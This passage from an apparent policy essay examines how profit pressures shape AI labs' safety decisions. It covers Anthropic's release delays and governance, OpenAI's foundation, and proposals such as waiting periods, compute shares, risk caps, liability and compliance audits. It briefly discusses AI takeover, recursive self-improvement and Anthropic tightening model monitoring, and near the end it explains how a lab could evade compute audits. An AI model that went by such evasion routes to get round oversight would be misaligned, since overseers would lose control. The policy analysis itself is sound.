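In the same essay, Amodei mentions two other recent delays. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and it limited its own staff's use of another model while it improved its monitoring. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company will experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. Amodei calls the delays costly but gives no figures, and outsiders can't tell how long they lasted or what Anthropic would have earned without them.

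Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed that the company delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect a model's weights from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't name the model or give the date, so this may or may not be the delay that Amodei announced later. Anthropic also told investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

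Investors didn't visibly punish the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. But 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) links the rise to rumours of better revenue in November. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that MSCI planned to add the company to its widely used stock indexes the next day. Many funds would therefore soon need the shares. A $2 billion loss of profit from the delay would be less than 0.2% of Anthropic's value, far too small to detect on a day when the price moved by 16%.

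### Who can refuse a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has properly assessed a model's risks and whether its release plans are adequate. Sharma points out that they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create. An extra check is sensible there because competition makes that argument the most tempting. But if the two officials judge a model to be safe enough, neither the board nor the Trust has to approve.

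The Trust's right to elect a majority of the directors is also weaker than it first appears. Ortutay describes how it works in practice:

- The Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself.
- Stockholders elect another three. The founders have 50.1% of these votes, so they can choose all three.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

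If the board split three to three over a release, the seventh director would decide. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't control everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the directors in a disagreement.

Outside shareholders have even less power to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma found that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and keep them throughout the case. At late-November prices, such a stake could cost around $100 billion.

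Whether Anthropic refuses a profitable release depends mostly on its founders. Their votes let them resist shareholders who want a faster release, but would also protect them if they became less cautious. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that has a strong personal reason to be careful, but Amodei has kept building more powerful models.

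On paper, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has more control over OpenAI than Anthropic's Trust has over Anthropic. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a release, and the company's directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions. Both companies are public benefit corporations, though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treats that status at Anthropic as more important than OpenAI's foundation. The foundation also received about 26% of OpenAI's shares, so, unlike the Trust, it has a lot of money at stake when a release is late.

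In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal endangered that sale. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but it showed that a board, even with formal power, can't easily overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors support. Higher profits make this harder, because staff have more to lose.

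Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes. They could accept a delay, and Alphabet's other profits would cover the cost, but no outside body has the job of insisting on a delay.

Public benefit corporation status makes it easier for a company's directors to refuse a profitable option, but doesn't require them to. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by rejecting such a high offer, whatever they thought of Musk as an owner, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests. Few public benefit corporations are listed on the stock market, and all the others are much smaller than Anthropic, so there is little evidence of how their directors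 behave when billions of dollars are at stake.

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can push the share price down by selling. A lower price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and would reduce the wealth of employees it needs to keep. EconoTimes reports that up to 303 million restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December. At the 30 November closing price, they would be worth about $32 billion, which gives their owners a strong interest in the company's next few results.

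Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, so they know whether they could afford to stop it. Anthropic probably could, given how much cash it holds. For a lab that has to raise new money every few months, the delay could drive away the investors it needs, even if its directors have the legal power to order one.

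## Rules that would make safety depend less on market position

A lab's directors can order a delay more easily if competitors have to delay too. A common rule, one that binds every competing lab at once, could therefore make caution cheaper even for a lab whose profits are under pressure. Many people in AI now favour deliberately slowing development, known as pacing, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would involve. The main proposals affect different links between profit and safety.

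| Proposal | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Common waiting period | The cost of delay |
| Minimum share of computing power for safety | The money for safety |
| Limit on capability research or on risk | The cost of delay, and how far speed can win the prize |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | The value at stake |
| Taxes and public research | The money for safety |
| Agreement between labs | The cost of delay |

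### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use a significantly more capable new model to help develop future ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models.

The lab could still sell the new model during the wait, so it wouldn't lose sales as it would if the release were delayed. But its next models would arrive later than they otherwise would have. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.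 If the law covered only large jumps in capability, a lab could improve its models in small steps and rarely have to wait.

By the earlier estimate, one of three equal labs would lose about 30% of its sales if it fell permanently 60 days behind. If a common rule delayed all three equally, most of that loss would disappear. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait on its own, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Lifland still expects the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout, to delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the lab's research continues during the delay.

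Requiring the same waiting period for every lab doesn't reduce the reward for being first, because the lab that finishes a model first also finishes waiting first and keeps its lead.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh. A smaller developer could therefore buy access to a new model and use it for research on the day of its release, while the lab that made it had to wait. Labs could forbid this in their terms of service, but they would struggle to distinguish a rival's research from ordinary programming.

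### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip designer Nvidia. Gan lists what each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
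- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

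The accord doesn't regulate how fast labs develop AI. Gan argues that it therefore won't slow the race, because a lab still gains as much as before by finishing a month earlier. Turning the four steps into law would still leave each lab free to choose its speed. The audits could reduce risk if they led labs to do more safety work. In Gan's race model, raising every lab's safety share of computing power from 5% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%, even though the labs respond by putting more into capability research. The model doesn't cover how well audits work, so its results don't rule out that a good auditor would prevent a disaster.

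Gan also compares restraint by one of three labs with a rule that binds all three. Without restraint, each lab spends 50% of its computing power on capability research.

| Research share after restraint | Chance of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

One lab acting alone achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would, nearly in proportion to its third of the industry. The bigger problem is that it becomes less likely to win the prize. By Gan's formulas, its chance falls from 33% to less than 15% if it cuts its research share to 5% and the other labs don't. A common rule leaves every lab with an equal chance.

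If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may not do the same. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe but also more to gain from extra speed. In the three-lab model, the potential loss matters more, and rivals slow down too, only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's other business. If it is worth less, they speed up.

### Minimum shares of computing power and caps on risk

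*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and at least 25% to safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so labs couldn't offset the extra safety work by moving faster. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period would last 33 months at 5%, instead of 18.

With limited exceptions, labs would have to publish all the code and results from the 25%. This would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety work, so auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Developers of cheaper models could also use the published safety methods for free.

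Dean and Larsen propose a looser limit of 15% on capability research. They estimate it would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year if it started in January 2027. Gan's formula gives about seven months but covers only the takeoff period. Dean and Larsen think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

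Another rule would cap the risk itself. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator could promise both a similar cap and a limit on delay, the latter to keep a foreign rival from pulling ahead.

In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody learned anything more about safety. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take about 17 months even if the lab used all its chips for it. If development may last at most 30 months, the regulator can keep to both the cap and the time limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

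A lab could comply by doing only safety research at first and then following its normal development path. If it started that path a year late, its computing power would have quadrupled, so it would need an eighth of its chips for capability research instead of half. When safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to work, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

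That 13% includes everything customers would have received in the first two years. A lab that depends on sales would have no revenue in that time, and its customers would switch to cheaper models outside the rule. Google could survive this more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the least burdensome plan of this kind needs only 7.5 months of preparation, and customers lose 4.1% of five years' service.

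### Liability and compulsory insurance

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies and opposes a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

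Liability gives a lab worth $1.5 trillion a strong reason to be careful, because a court could make it pay for a great deal of harm. An open-weight developer worth $1 billion has much less to lose, and a foreign one may have no assets that the court can reach.

Compulsory insurance would turn the possible loss from a future disaster into a yearly bill. Suppose every company that sells access to a highly capable model had to carry $100 billion of cover. If premiums equalled expected losses, a lab with a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that size would pay $2 billion a year, and one with a 0.5% chance would pay $500 million. The riskier lab could save $1.5 billion a year by becoming as safe as the other, whatever its profit margins.

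Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base such prices, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger harm that the same conduct risked. If an AI agent did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the extra damages would be about $1 billion.

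An insurance requirement could also cover the companies that host open-weight models. Most users of a very large model such as Kimi K3 need a host, but the requirement would be hard to enforce on people who run smaller models on their own machines.

### Taxes and public research

Public funding would protect safety research from a fall in labs' profits. At August's revenue rate, a 1% levy on the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would have raised about $1 billion a year. That is less than the $1.5 billion or so that Anthropic's safety computing seems to cost. The levy would also raise less during a price war, so general taxation would be a steadier source. Public researchers would also need access to frontier models and enough chips, and money alone may not secure either.

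A tax on capability research could slow the race too, but only if it were enormous. In Gan's race model, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5% because it improves the lab's odds of winning. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, that is nearly $38 billion, about as much as Anthropic spends on all its computing in a year.

Better safety research may also encourage labs to go faster. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old speed. But the labs would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

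### Agreements between competitors

Labs could agree to slow down, but agreements between competitors to hold back products are suspect under antitrust law, and for good reason. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two labs that maximized their joint profit released new models less often than two competing labs, and buyers were worse off.

US law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan would treat agreements on safety standards and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that the model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring says even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories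 plan to meet regularly to set standards.

A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would work without an agreement among them. It could also punish cheating, whereas in Gan's model a voluntary pledge on speed collapses because each lab gains by breaking it. If labs did make an agreement, customers could switch to cheaper models, which would limit how far the labs could use it to raise prices but also make it harder to sustain.

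### Whose profits the rules would protect

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Regulatory capture is when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he had already argued in September that labs don't need the government's permission to slow down. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

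Other critics share the suspicion. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative National Review, says Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, supports regulation but opposes having Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

The wrong safety rule could increase a frontier lab's profits. In the earlier pricing example, a lab with a model of quality 1 earns 0.05 per potential buyer when a free model has a quality of 0.8. If a safety law took the free model off the market, the lab could raise its price from 0.10 to 0.50 and earn 0.25, five times as much. Fixed compliance costs can also protect large companies. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take 0.06% of revenue at a lab that earns $80 billion, but 5% at one that earns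 $1 billion.

A waiting period that applies only to frontier labs doesn't protect them from developers of cheaper models, because it slows the labs but not those rivals. It could still reduce competition among the labs themselves. The leaders of several labs called for limits on the same day, which could mean that they share a fear of the technology or that they would all earn more by moving slowly together. Their motives are hard to judge from outside, but Congress can check whether a bill exempts small developers, keeps open-weight models on the market and leaves enforcement to people without a stake in the labs.

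Sacks is right that a lab can slow down alone. Anthropic could probably wait longer than 14 days, and its request that everyone wait 60 to 90 days is a fair reason for doubt. But a lab may sincerely want a slower race and still refuse to give up more than half its chance of winning.

### Whether customers would leave for cheaper models

Rules that apply only to frontier models can widen the price gap with cheaper models by adding to the cost of each use, or narrow it by slowing the frontier's progress. This table uses the earlier pricing example, with a frontier model of quality 1 and a free model of quality 0.5.

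| Effect of the rule | Price gap | Lab's profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Adds 0.05 to the frontier model's cost per buyer | 0.275 | 0.101 |
| Adds 0.05 to both models' costs | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Slows the frontier, so its lead falls to 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

Requiring insurance and misuse filters adds to the cost of each use. If the rules apply only to frontier models, the price gap between those and open-weight models widens, and some customers leave. If the rules also apply to companies that host open-weight models, the frontier lab's profit doesn't change. Waiting periods and limits on research shrink the frontier lab's lead, so customers won't pay as much extra for its models.

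Guaranteeing customers a minimum share of computing power could narrow the price gap much further. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. If a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%, as Demirer and colleagues estimated, labs would have to cut prices by around 60% to sell all that computing power. A million tokens from Fable 5 would then cost about $8 instead of $20, close to the $6 for a near-frontier open-weight model. This extrapolates far from a short-run estimate, and labs might use some of the chips to meet demand they now turn away. Still, it suggests such a rule could win customers back from cheaper models.

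A rule that slows the frontier is riskier for labs if open-weight developers keep their pace. A two-month slowdown could halve a lead of about four months. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slower American frontier would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The lead would then shrink by less than two months.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage may protect the country's position, but it doesn't stop an American company from replacing Claude with a Chinese model. It also depends on export controls continuing to work. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an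 agreement with China.

### Checking that labs comply

Each rule requires an inspector to check something different, as Gan sets out.

| Rule | What the inspector must check |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | How the lab classifies its computing, and the safety research it publishes |
| Delay before using a new model for research | Which model the lab's researchers use |
| Complete pause | That no chips train or improve models |
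| Cap on risk | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

A risk cap is the hardest to enforce because assessors can't measure the danger directly and may disagree about it. But according to Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), even the waiting period depends on reliable records of computing use. Without them, a lab could run the forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

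Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method of logging each job isn't secure enough to verify a slowdown. Even with better auditing, an error of 6% of all computing would let a lab limited to using 5% for research secretly use 11%. By Gan's formula, the lab would finish almost six months before its rivals, and its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 43%. Under a 15% limit, the same cheating would save it only about two months. Stricter limits therefore need more accurate audits, because they make a little cheating more valuable.
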